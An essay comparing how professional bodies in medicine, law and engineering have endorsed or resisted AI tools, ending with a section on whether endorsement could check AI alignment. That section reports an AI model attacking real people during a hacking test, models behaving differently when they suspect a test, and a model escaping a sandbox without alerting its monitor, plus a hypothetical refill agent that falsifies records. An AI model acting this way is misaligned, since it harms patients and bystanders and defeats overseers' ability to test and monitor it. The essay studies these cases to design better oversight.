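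Companies pay for their own assessments. IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* lists $499 a year to register a product that has had a basic assessment and a one-time fee of $2,999 to upgrade to full certification. Individual assessors pay $999 a year for a licence. IEEE expects its partner organisations to set their own prices for assessments, so the total cost could be much higher. The association's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* tells companies that the mark can bring faster sales, lower liability and cheaper insurance.

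At least three systems have passed. The second known is customs software from the Austrian company Digicust, which the German testing firm TÜV SÜD certified in summer 2024 after a process of about a year. The third is ThinQ ON, a smart-home hub made by LG Electronics. IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* calls the hub the first AI product in the world to receive the mark. That seems to conflict with the earlier certificates, unless IEEE counts only some kinds of product. IEEE keeps a registry of certified products, but its 2024 announcement gave a total only for assessors (167 in 28 countries).

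The LG certificate also raises a question about independence. LG's research arm, LG AI Research, is an authorised assessor and has said it plans to prioritise the products of LG affiliates and global partners. IEEE reviews the results separately before it grants a certificate, but an assessor from the applicant's corporate group has an interest in a favourable result and helps assemble the evidence that IEEE sees.

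### When there are more designs than one engineer can check

In practice, responsible charge limits how many designs one engineer can sign. If a proper check of a small structure takes four hours and an engineer spends 2,000 hours a year checking, that engineer can sign 500 designs a year. If one design in 200 has a dangerous flaw and the engineer catches nine out of ten, one flawed design will get through about every four years.

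Now suppose an AI tool lets the firm produce 5,000 designs a year, leaving the same engineer 24 minutes to check each one. If a check that short catches only half the flaws, 12 or 13 dangerous designs will get through every year, all with a valid seal. The AI in this example makes mistakes no more often than people do, so the harm comes from the larger number of designs and the hurried checking.

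Under NSPE's definition, this engineer is no longer in responsible charge and should refuse to sign. But neither the ethics board's opinion nor ASCE's policy specifies how long a check should take or how many designs one person may seal. A licensing board would probably learn of the problem only after a complaint or a collapse. Meanwhile, the engineer's employer would have a strong reason to want more signatures.

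Firms could hire more engineers to check designs, though this would use up much of the saving from AI. They could also divide the work, but then each engineer may assume that someone else is responsible for the whole. An article from the State of Minnesota describes a building project on which the engineer for the precast concrete was responsible only for the components, and a review found that no licensed engineer was in charge of the overall structure. AI did not cause this gap, and the project's leaders quickly corrected it.

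Litigators check a random sample of discarded documents, but sampling works less well for structures. A lawsuit can tolerate some missed emails, whereas dangerous designs must be much rarer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one design in 10,000 is dangerous, engineers would have to check about 30,000 designs and find none dangerous. An update to the AI could then make the result out of date.

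Independent checks are more promising. British Columbia requires an engineer who did not work on a structural design to review it before construction and document the review. Firms could combine this review with software checks. The engineer would restrict the AI to a narrow family of designs, such as warehouse roofs within a certain span, and run every design through a conventional analysis program unconnected to the AI. People would then examine any design that came close to a limit and a random sample of the rest.

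An engineer working this way might know far more about how reliable the designs are than one who skimmed each drawing. But NSPE requires a licensed engineer, or someone under that engineer's supervision, to make the engineering decisions personally. Licensing boards would have to decide whether setting the limits and choosing the checks counts as making those decisions for a roof the engineer has never looked at.

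## How evidence, payment, liability and territory moved the bodies

Bar associations and civil engineers accepted AI tools without citing a test of how well any of them worked. Anesthesiologists opposed a sedation machine that had beaten the older drugs in a randomised trial. Evidence doesn't determine what a professional body will do. Payment, worry about legal exposure, and a wish to protect members' territory may also influence its decision.

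| Case | What the body did | Best evidence at the time | Who decided | Who earned from it | Whose work it displaced | Could the body stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation machine | Anesthesiologists' society opposed approval, then advised on use | Randomised trial of 1,000 patients, measuring blood oxygen | FDA, then hospitals | Ethicon, about $50 a case | Anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists | No, but a hospital's own anesthesiologists perhaps could |
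| Older mammogram software | College of Radiology defended it | Laboratory tests, then a large observational study that found no clear benefit | Congress, through Medicare payment | Mostly the clinics that owned the machines | Nobody | No |
| Retinal screening | Diabetes Association accepted it | Trial of 900 people against expert graders | The association's guideline committee | Software makers and clinics | Remote readers and some optometrists | No |
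| Colonoscopy software | One panel for, one against, one undecided | 44 randomised trials, measuring polyps | The three panels | Software makers, and doctors through follow-up examinations | Nobody | No |
| Radiology practice parameter | College of Radiology told sites how to test and use AI | No graded evidence | The college's council | The college, through registry fees | Nobody, though it keeps non-readers out | No, but it can withhold recognition |
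| Document review | Sedona Conference questioned manual review | Comparisons with human reviewers | Judges | Software companies, while clients saved money | Lawyers hired for first reading | No, but a judge could |
| Generative AI in law | Bars allowed it on conditions | No product tests cited | Ethics committees and courts | Software companies, and lawyers on flat fees | Lawyers who bill by the hour | Some bars can prosecute the lawyer |
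| AI in engineering design | Societies allowed it under a licensed engineer | No product tests cited | The societies | Software makers and design firms | Unclear, perhaps junior staff | No, but licensing boards can discipline the engineer |

These eight cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can show that an explanation fails somewhere but not how often it holds. They leave out decisions that drew little attention, including every case in which a society looked at a tool and ignored it. They also overlap, since the American College of Radiology appears twice. The possible causes tend to occur together, too. The sedation machine threatened anesthesiologists' income, took over their work and could have killed someone, so we can't tell from that case alone which of these mattered most.

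### Where the evidence led and where it didn't

The explanation that evidence drove the decisions fits retinal screening best. The American Diabetes Association accepted automated systems only after the trial was published. The explanation also fits two of the colonoscopy panels, which withheld support because they lacked good evidence on cancers and deaths. It fits document review too, where the first judge to approve the software cited a comparison with human reviewers.

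The College of Radiology did not follow the evidence when it defended the older mammogram software, since Fenton's study had already found little benefit from it. The bar associations and engineering societies had no measurements to follow. Evidence only partly explains the sedation decision, because the trial never compared the machine with an anesthesiologist and the society could oppose the machine without ignoring the results. In colonoscopy, three panels read the same trials and reached three different verdicts, so the evidence limited their options but did not determine which one they chose.

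In the rest of medicine too, advice is often stronger than the evidence for it. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 American medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. The societies rated 30% of the recommendations as strong, but only 10% of all the recommendations had strong evidence. Of the strong recommendations, 73% lacked strong evidence.

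That last figure overstates the problem a little, because GRADE allows a strong recommendation on moderate evidence, and about a third of the strong recommendations had moderate evidence. The other 40% or so are harder to defend, because they had weak evidence, none at all, or evidence that the society had not rated. Societies that used standard GRADE matched strength to evidence more closely than those that used a modified version (0.77 against 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but this may be because careful societies are more likely to choose standard GRADE. The study excluded the College of Radiology's documents, so its results don't directly cover the body that issued the most detailed rules on AI.

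### What each body accepted as proof

The software's accuracy in the retinal trial depends heavily on which experts it is compared with. It caught 87% of the cases that a specialist reading centre identified. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. The software may therefore be better than the examination a patient would otherwise have had, but the comparison is rough because those studies involved different patients.

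The sedation and colonoscopy trials measured surrogate outcomes, blood oxygen and polyps. None of the bodies had a trial showing that a tool saved lives or sight. Such trials are extremely rare for medical AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports a search for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for only 34 devices, and studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three. It covered one trial registry and one publication database, so it may have missed some. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a society that required evidence on patient outcomes could endorse very few devices.

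Many devices lack even weaker evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices approved up to August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study and that only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. It also cites research which found that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways too, but the figure gives societies a reason to ask for at least a test of accuracy.

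Local testing, which the College of Radiology and litigators both rely on, checks whether a tool works at one site. The retinal system shows why a site might want its own test. An almost identical version had caught 97% of cases on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. The trial's researchers attributed the gap partly to a tougher standard of comparison and partly to photography, since clinic staff had only four hours of training. A local test would reveal a problem with the photographs, but not whether patients benefit.

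The bars and engineering societies mostly asked what a professional owes a client or the public when using an AI tool, which no trial can answer. But their rules also rely on the assumption that a lawyer who checks a draft will catch its errors, and that an engineer can supervise software much as one supervises an intern. A bar or society could test these assumptions about how people behave by planting known errors in AI-written work and counting how many its members find.

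### How often guidelines recommend AI

Nobody appears to have counted how often ordinary clinical guidelines recommend AI, or recorded the grade of evidence behind those recommendations. Researchers have instead reviewed documents about AI. *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied two checklists, AGREE II and RIGHT, which cover how a group developed a guideline and how fully it reported the process. Some checklist items did not suit documents on AI, especially consensus statements and technical standards. The reviewers did not assess whether the clinical advice was sound, so a document could score well and still recommend a poor tool.

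Professional bodies also seem more willing to praise AI in general than to recommend a particular use. *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology* reported that two large American heart organisations had jointly endorsed AI's role in improving cardiovascular outcomes, but that no major cardiology society had issued formal guidelines on generative AI.

A closer comparison comes from gastroenterology. According to *The utility of artificial intelligence in visualization of pediatric gastrointestinal mucosa*, a task force of the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published consensus statements in January 2025 that stressed AI's potential to improve detection and diagnosis. Within three months, the panels that had to weigh the benefits and harms of one use had reached three different conclusions. The type of document may matter as much as who writes it, because panels can focus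 on potential in a consensus statement but have to state how sure they are in a graded guideline.

### Payment before and after an endorsement

Many people who write guidelines have financial ties to industry. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites a review of 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors, 45% of whom had at least one conflict of interest. The share ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. In the ten studies that looked for undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received them.

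Many of the organisations also take money from industry. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* surveyed 95 medical organisations whose guidelines appeared in a national database in 2012. Sixty of them (63%) reported receiving funds from a drug or device company. Only 51% of the guidelines included a statement on whether committee members had financial ties.

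Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, looked up the 25 people who wrote the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards in a federal database of industry payments. Eight had received money in the previous year and 12 in the previous three years. Shigeta and colleagues call the eight a minority, but the database covered only the 15 who were doctors based in the United States. Among those, the figures are eight of 15 and 12 of 15.

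The study does not report whether any of the money came from makers of retinal software, so it is not evidence that the association accepted AI because of payments. Of 471 recommendations by the association, 93.2% encouraged a treatment, test or other intervention, and 20.6% rested on expert opinion. A favourable recommendation on AI screening was therefore not unusual.

It is harder to establish whether ties change the advice. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* pooled studies that compared documents with and without conflicted authors or funding. Guidelines with financial conflicts were 26% more likely to recommend the drug or device. For example, if half of the guidelines without conflicts favoured a drug, about 63% of those with conflicts would. But this result came from only 86 guidelines, and the plausible range ran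 from 7% less likely to 69% more likely.

When the reviewers added committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the estimate was again 26%, with a narrower range of 9% to 44%. They had not planned this analysis. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review also compared documents that might have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. And companies tend to hire experts who already like their products, so the opinion may come before the payment. The most reasonable reading is that the effect is modest.

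The colonoscopy panels fit this only loosely, since the European and American panels both included people with industry ties but reached different verdicts.

Fees for using a tool may matter more than consulting payments, because they reach far more members. The College of Radiology opposed the extra payment for the older mammogram software, but defended the software once its members were collecting Medicare's fee. For retinal screening, the endorsement came before the national price. Insurers consult guidelines when deciding what to cover, as *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* points out, so a fee can result from an endorsement.

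Two cases go against the payment explanation. Bars told lawyers not to charge for hours that AI had saved, and the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend software that would have brought its members more follow-up colonoscopies. The contrast between the mammogram software and the sedation machine suggests that payment better explains how widely a tool spreads afterwards.

### Legal exposure and the duty to check

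Lawyers certify their searches and sign their briefs, and engineers seal their drawings. In both professions, the guidance on AI puts the duty to check its output on the person a court or licensing board can punish. The College of Radiology's rule on qualified end-users did much the same.

Guidelines can also affect malpractice cases directly. According to *Position* (2026), the American Law Institute recently clarified the legal role of guidelines when it revised its standard for medical negligence. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often cite its summaries of the law. A society that writes "should" about an AI tool has to consider how a court will interpret the word, which helps explain why the College of Radiology attached a disclaimer to its rules.

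The colonoscopy panels disagreed over cancers, extra examinations and what patients would want, so legal exposure does little to explain their verdicts. Fear of a lawsuit may have kept radiologists using mammogram software that didn't help, but it could also make a primary care doctor refuse an automated eye test. Legal exposure therefore can't predict whether a tool will be adopted or refused. It better explains the conditions in the guidance, particularly who must check and who must sign.

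A stronger test would compare countries. Sweden and New Zealand compensate many injured patients without requiring them to prove that a doctor was negligent. If legal exposure drives the insistence on human review, medical societies there should be noticeably more accepting of autonomous AI than American societies with similar evidence and staffing.

### Protecting members' work

Territory is a good explanation for the sedation case, the College of Radiology's definition of who may use imaging AI, and the ban on software that gives the public legal advice. It also fits the engineers' proposal to hold AI developers to the standards of a licensed engineer. Abbott's theory of professional jurisdiction would predict the position each profession took.

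Researchers call this kind of motive a professional or guild interest. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, give the example of a heart disease trial that compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass operations, which surgeons perform. After five years the main combined outcome did not differ between the groups, but more of the stent patients had died. The chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned because the manuscript played down the deaths, and the European surgeons' association withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists. The stent manufacturer had sponsored the trial, so financial and professional interests were both involved.

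Authors rarely declare such interests. A widely used disclosure form has 12 items on money and one for everything else. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed any other kind. They also warn that there is limited evidence on whether guild interests change advice.

Cochrane found one relevant study, which concerned mammography. Guidelines that radiologists helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening. The study compared only 12 guidelines, so the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to nearly five times as likely.

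There is much better evidence that medical associations fight over what each profession may do. The AMA's *What tops the state advocacy agenda for doctors in 2026* counts more than 150 state bills defeated in 2025 that would have let other professions do more. The AMA worked with over 35 state medical associations and more than ten national specialty societies, though some of the bills would probably have failed anyway. The AMA's *Scope of Practice* describes more than 100 bills defeated earlier, which affected nurse anesthetists and optometrists among others, and says that all of those bills threatened patient safety. Healthcare Dive reports that medical societies cited such laws as a concern more often than anything else, including the regulation of AI.

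*A 10-year comparative analysis of medical and surgical specialty lobbying* puts the AMA's lobbying spending at about $21 million in 2023. In *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, McMichael (2017) compared political contributions in state elections with each state's laws. Where doctors' groups spent more, states were more likely to restrict nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Spending by hospital groups, whose members employ all three professions, had the opposite effect. Nurses' groups had a smaller influence. We would expect this pattern if each group lobbied for its own interest, but it doesn't show which laws were better for patients.

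Rival professional bodies can also unite against an outsider. *Keeping vigil over the profession*, a study of nurse anesthetists, describes ongoing conflict between their association, which kept a full-time lobbyist near the Capitol, and the anesthesiologists' society. Yet the two organisations jointly defended the limits on who may give propofol. Both groups stood to lose work if those limits were relaxed, but both also knew how to rescue a patient who had stopped breathing.

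The territorial explanation doesn't easily account for ophthalmologists and Italian radiologists, who supported AI that does some of their image reading, though shortages of specialists and the prospect of other work help explain why. Law also looks like an exception because it accepted software for document review, but judges and senior lawyers approved the software, while lawyers on short contracts lost the work. It may be more accurate to say that a profession protects the work of the members who run it, but this explanation is also harder to disprove, since some members of every profession keep their jobs.

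### Tools that assist and tools that replace

Most of the bodies asked for less evidence when a tool assisted their members than when it could replace them. The College of Radiology was far stricter about software that reads scans on its own than about the older mammogram software. Bars let lawyers use chatbots that sometimes invent cases, but in most states a company takes a legal risk by offering a similar chatbot to tenants.

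A stricter standard for software that works alone is partly justified, because a professional may catch an assistive tool's mistakes. How much stricter it should be depends on how many mistakes the professional catches. Suppose software misses ten of every 100 brain bleeds, and a radiologist reading the same scans finds five of those ten. Software working alone would have to miss no more than five to be as safe. If radiologists come to rely on the software and find only one of the ten, software working alone could miss up to nine and be as safe. The professional bodies seldom had data on how many mistakes professionals catch, so they could not know how much stricter the standard should be.

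Two of the three panels declined to recommend the colonoscopy software, even though it assists the doctor and had been tested in 44 randomised trials. All three had to weigh estimates of cancers and extra examinations, whereas no bar committee did this for a chatbot. This suggests that professional bodies can use a formal procedure to hold an assisting tool to a high standard even when their members stand to gain.

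Retinal screening departs from the pattern in the other direction, since the Diabetes Association accepted software that replaces the reader based on one main accuracy trial. Few of its members read retinal photographs for a living. The College of Radiology, whose members do read images for a living, asked the FDA to wait at about the same time. Bodies may therefore be stricter only when a tool would replace their own members. But a missed eye disease is less urgent than a missed brain bleed, and the two organisations were judging different products.

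### When safety and territory lead to the same rule

An anesthesiologist could accept the points above about income and lobbying and still defend the rule that a specialist must be nearby. The rule protects the specialist's work, but it also means someone can open a blocked airway. Professions usually claim work that is dangerous in untrained hands, so self-interest and concern for safety will often lead to the same rule.

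Changes in the law offer one way to test the safety argument. In *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, McMichael (2025) examined what happened when states relaxed their restrictions and found little sign that either group began offering specialty services, though nurse practitioners may have specialised more in rural areas. McMichael concludes that this weakens the claim that looser laws endanger patients by changing the care these practitioners give. But the study did not compare deaths or errors, and practitioners doing the same work with less supervision could still do it worse.

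The most useful observation would be how a professional society responds when good evidence goes against its rule on an AI tool. A society concerned with safety should relax the rule if a large trial finds that less specialised staff using the tool harm no more patients than the society's own members do. If it keeps the rule and raises a new objection, protecting territory becomes the more likely motive. The society would need to say before the trial which result would change its mind, because otherwise it can always find a fault in the trial.

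The larger follow-up study of the sedation machine would have come close to this if Ethicon had finished it. If the study had succeeded, the anesthesiologists' society would have had to accept the result or explain why it didn't.

Researchers could more easily test whether income drives specialists' objections by comparing anesthesiologists who are paid differently. Those who earn a fee for each case lose much more income than salaried ones when a machine takes over routine cases. Researchers could show both groups the same trial results and ask whether they would let a nurse run the machine. If the two groups objected equally often, income would be a poor explanation, though both might still be defending their specialty's standing.

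## Whether professional endorsement could check an AI system's alignment

The professional bodies in these eight cases asked whether a tool was accurate, whether it would help patients, or who should check its work. They had little reason to ask whether it would cheat. Software that marks polyps can do nothing else, but an AI agent that handles prescription refills can do more. It could skip the question about side effects, record that the patient had none, and renew the prescription. If a doctor would also have renewed it, a test of accuracy would count the case as a success.

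It would still be a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour follows the intentions and values people want it to serve, including in untested situations. More serious failures have already happened. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

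### What a checkpoint would need

An alignment checkpoint blocks the use of a system unless someone independent is satisfied that its alignment is good enough. Whoever runs the checkpoint needs the power to keep the system out of clinics or offices. The tests have to examine conduct as well as accuracy, for instance by giving an agent a deadline that it can meet only by skipping a required step. The testers can't depend on the developer for their income or their choice of tests, and they have to approve a specific version of the model, not just a product name.

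Professional bodies also need a way to withdraw approval and a way to tell when they should. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends releasing systems in stages, monitoring them in use and reauthorising them periodically.

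The existing forms of endorsement meet few of these requirements:

| Form | Power to stop use | Tests of conduct | Independence from the developer | Link to a version | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics opinion or position statement | None over the system | None | Usually, though some bars have deals with vendors | None | By publishing a new one |
| Graded guideline | None, though buyers may follow it | None; panels weigh accuracy and patient outcomes | Partial, since some panellists have industry ties | Rare; most cover a class of tools | At the next update |
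| Site accreditation | Can only refuse to accredit the site | None planned beyond local performance | Mostly | Sites list versions, but the college doesn't approve them | From a site, not a model |
| Billing code | Can make a service hard to bill for | None | Mostly | None | By deleting or merging the code |
| Product seal | None | A review of documents | Weak if the applicant's own group assesses it | Names a product, which may change later | Possible in principle |

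The American College of Radiology's planned accreditation comes closest to checking alignment, because reviewers will examine a site's records and can refuse to approve it. But they will judge how well a hospital manages its software, so a well-run hospital could pass while using a badly aligned model. In engineering, someone in responsible charge can refuse to seal a design, but the refusal blocks only that design and the AI stays in use.

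### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a professional society did decide to test conduct, and ran an agent through 900 trials without seeing any misconduct. If the true rate of misconduct is p, the chance of 900 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.33%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives almost the same answer. An agent that misbehaved at this rate would misbehave about 3,300 times in a million refills. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the society would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, as with the engineers' designs. If it saw one failure, it would need about 47,000 trials in total.

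These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times. If the 900 trials were 30 scenarios run 30 times each, and the agent nearly always did the same thing in a given scenario, the society would have learned about only 30 situations. The highest plausible rate would then be about 9.5%.

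Someone also has to read the results. At ten minutes a trial, reading 30,000 trials would take an expert 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A large society might pay for that once, but probably not for every update. Another AI could do most of the reading, but then the society would have to find out how often that AI misses misconduct.

### When the model recognises a test

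Even 30,000 clean trials are of little use if the model behaves differently outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技.

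A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes a narrower measure that Anthropic used in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

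A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% also came from a test, so the rate in real use is unknown.

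The arithmetic above changes a great deal if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in 96% of 900 trials. Only the other 36 provide information about its conduct in use, and if all 36 are clean, a misconduct rate of up to about 8% is still possible. If the figure is 43% instead, 513 trials remain and the limit is about 0.6%. At the 96% level, the society would need about 750,000 trials to get 30,000 useful ones. It might not be able to identify the useful ones, since a model does not always write down that it suspects a test.

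Awareness of being tested can also make a model's conduct worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A professional society that dismissed bad results on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested would therefore be mistaken.

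Monitoring a system in use avoids part of this problem, but it is also becoming harder. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties monitoring depends on are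 weakening faster than expected.

A professional society could make its tests harder for an AI agent to recognise by building them into its members' ordinary work. For example, a clinic might add refill requests for invented patients to a normal day's requests. The society could also run the same case with and without a hint that someone is watching, and measure how much the agent's behaviour differs. A large difference would be a reason to withhold approval even if the agent did well in both versions.

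### What professions could contribute

Professions already have detailed rules for how someone in a given role should behave, whereas much of alignment research has taken people's preferences as its target. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a system with a broad job. People's preferences change and differ from one context to another, and adding up many people's preferences can produce a morally unacceptable result. Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate.

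If a patient with a cold wants antibiotics, an AI system that aims to satisfy the patient would prescribe them, whereas one that follows a good doctor's standards would explain that they won't help. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have worked through thousands of such conflicts in codes, opinions and disciplinary cases, and a professional society could turn these into tests. For example, the engineers' Case 24-02, in which an engineer sealed plans after a cursory review, could become a test of whether a design agent warns that nobody has checked its drawings. The testers would have to write new versions of the cases, because the published answers may be in a model's training data.

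The argument by Tan and colleagues supports giving professions a role in setting these standards, but not sole control. Patients and clients also have a stake, and may care more than professionals do about cost or getting help at night. The argument is also a philosophical one about what systems should aim for. Professions have far less experience of checking whether a system meets such a standard when the system might recognise the test.

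Members would also see failures that tests could miss. If 10,000 clinicians each used an agent 1,000 times a year, a fault that occurred once in 10,000 uses would occur about 1,000 times. Even if clinicians noticed only a tenth of these and reported a tenth of those, the society would get about ten reports, while a test of 30,000 trials would produce about three failures. The radiologists' Assess-AI registry already collects data from many sites, though it measures agreement, not conduct. Reports from members would work best for obvious faults, such as an agent contacting the wrong patient, because a subtler fault, such as a false entry in a record, could go unnoticed for years.

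Finally, professions can put pressure on developers through their members and through buyers. A state bar could discipline a lawyer for letting an untested agent contact clients. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints American Medical Association (AMA) policy that insurers should pay for clinical AI only if it has clinical validation and high-quality evidence. The AMA also opposes payment for any system whose contract stops users from disclosing flaws or patient harm. It could add evidence of good conduct to these conditions, which would give developers that sell to hospitals a reason to provide it.

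### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some proposals would go further and give AI a legal status similar to a clinician's. Tyroch, a doctor who opposes the idea, lists two. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would make it possible for FDA-approved AI to prescribe drugs. The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Texas, has written a model state law for an autonomous AI provider.

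A licence modelled on a doctor's could meet more of the requirements for a checkpoint than any existing endorsement. A doctor passes exams, practises under supervision, and can lose the licence for misconduct. A licensing body could examine a particular model version, limit it to certain tasks, supervise its work, and require a new examination after each major update. If the body suspended the licence, every copy of the model would have to stop. Voluntary societies lack the power to halt use.

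But some of the reasons for trusting a licensed doctor do not apply to an AI model. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners assume that someone who answers those questions well can probably handle related ones. A model can do very well on an exam and still fail at something a student would find easy. Doctors can also lose their livelihood, which gives them a reason to behave well when nobody is watching. The threat of suspension might lead a company to test its model more carefully, but there is little reason to expect it to influence the model directly. And a bad doctor harms the patients of one practice, whereas a flaw in a licensed model could simultaneously affect every clinic that uses it.

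Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft model laws against independent licences for AI. In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates asked for a study of how governments might regulate and license autonomous AI, according to the resolution text reproduced by Awesome Capital (2026). The AMA has since been blunter, answering the question in the headline of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI".

### Utah goes ahead

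Utah has let AI do part of a doctor's job without issuing it a licence or waiting for the profession's approval. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. On 6 January 2026 the state made an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions. The system may not start new drugs, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

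The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, also objected. It wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and called for its immediate suspension. Eleven of the 14 members signed, eight doctors and three physician assistants. They argued that each refill needs a new clinical decision because a patient's condition or other drugs may have changed. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list of 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

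State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they told the board that its role was advisory and that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They noted that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, doctors would review renewals soon after the system issued them, and in the third they would check a random sample. The officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the results and comment on future proposals.

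By then the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, according to News From The States. In July the head of the AI office told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the system had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

In October a second company, Nolla Health, announced approval for AI that issues new prescriptions. Adults in Utah can use its app to get creams and other topical treatments for acne, though not for severe cases. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports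 that the company worked with the state medical board before launch, so the board's complaint may have had some effect, though being consulted did not give the board a veto.

These stages are sensible for acne creams but would protect poorly against a rare, serious fault. If the first 100 patients have no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could still be 0.6%. If a doctor then checks 50 prescriptions a week, a fault that affects one prescription in 10,000 would have only a 23% chance of appearing in the sample within a year. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Some of the disagreements may be matters of taste, but a few could be dangerous.

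Limiting what the system can do protects patients better, because a system that can only choose from treatments approved in advance has few ways to misbehave. Doctronic's system has more ways to misbehave because it has to ask patients about side effects and other drugs. A doctor who approves a renewal after reading only the system's summary wouldn't know if the summary was false, so reviewers would have to compare some summaries with the full conversations.

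Federal law may also limit what Utah can permit. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### The AMA's "augmented intelligence"

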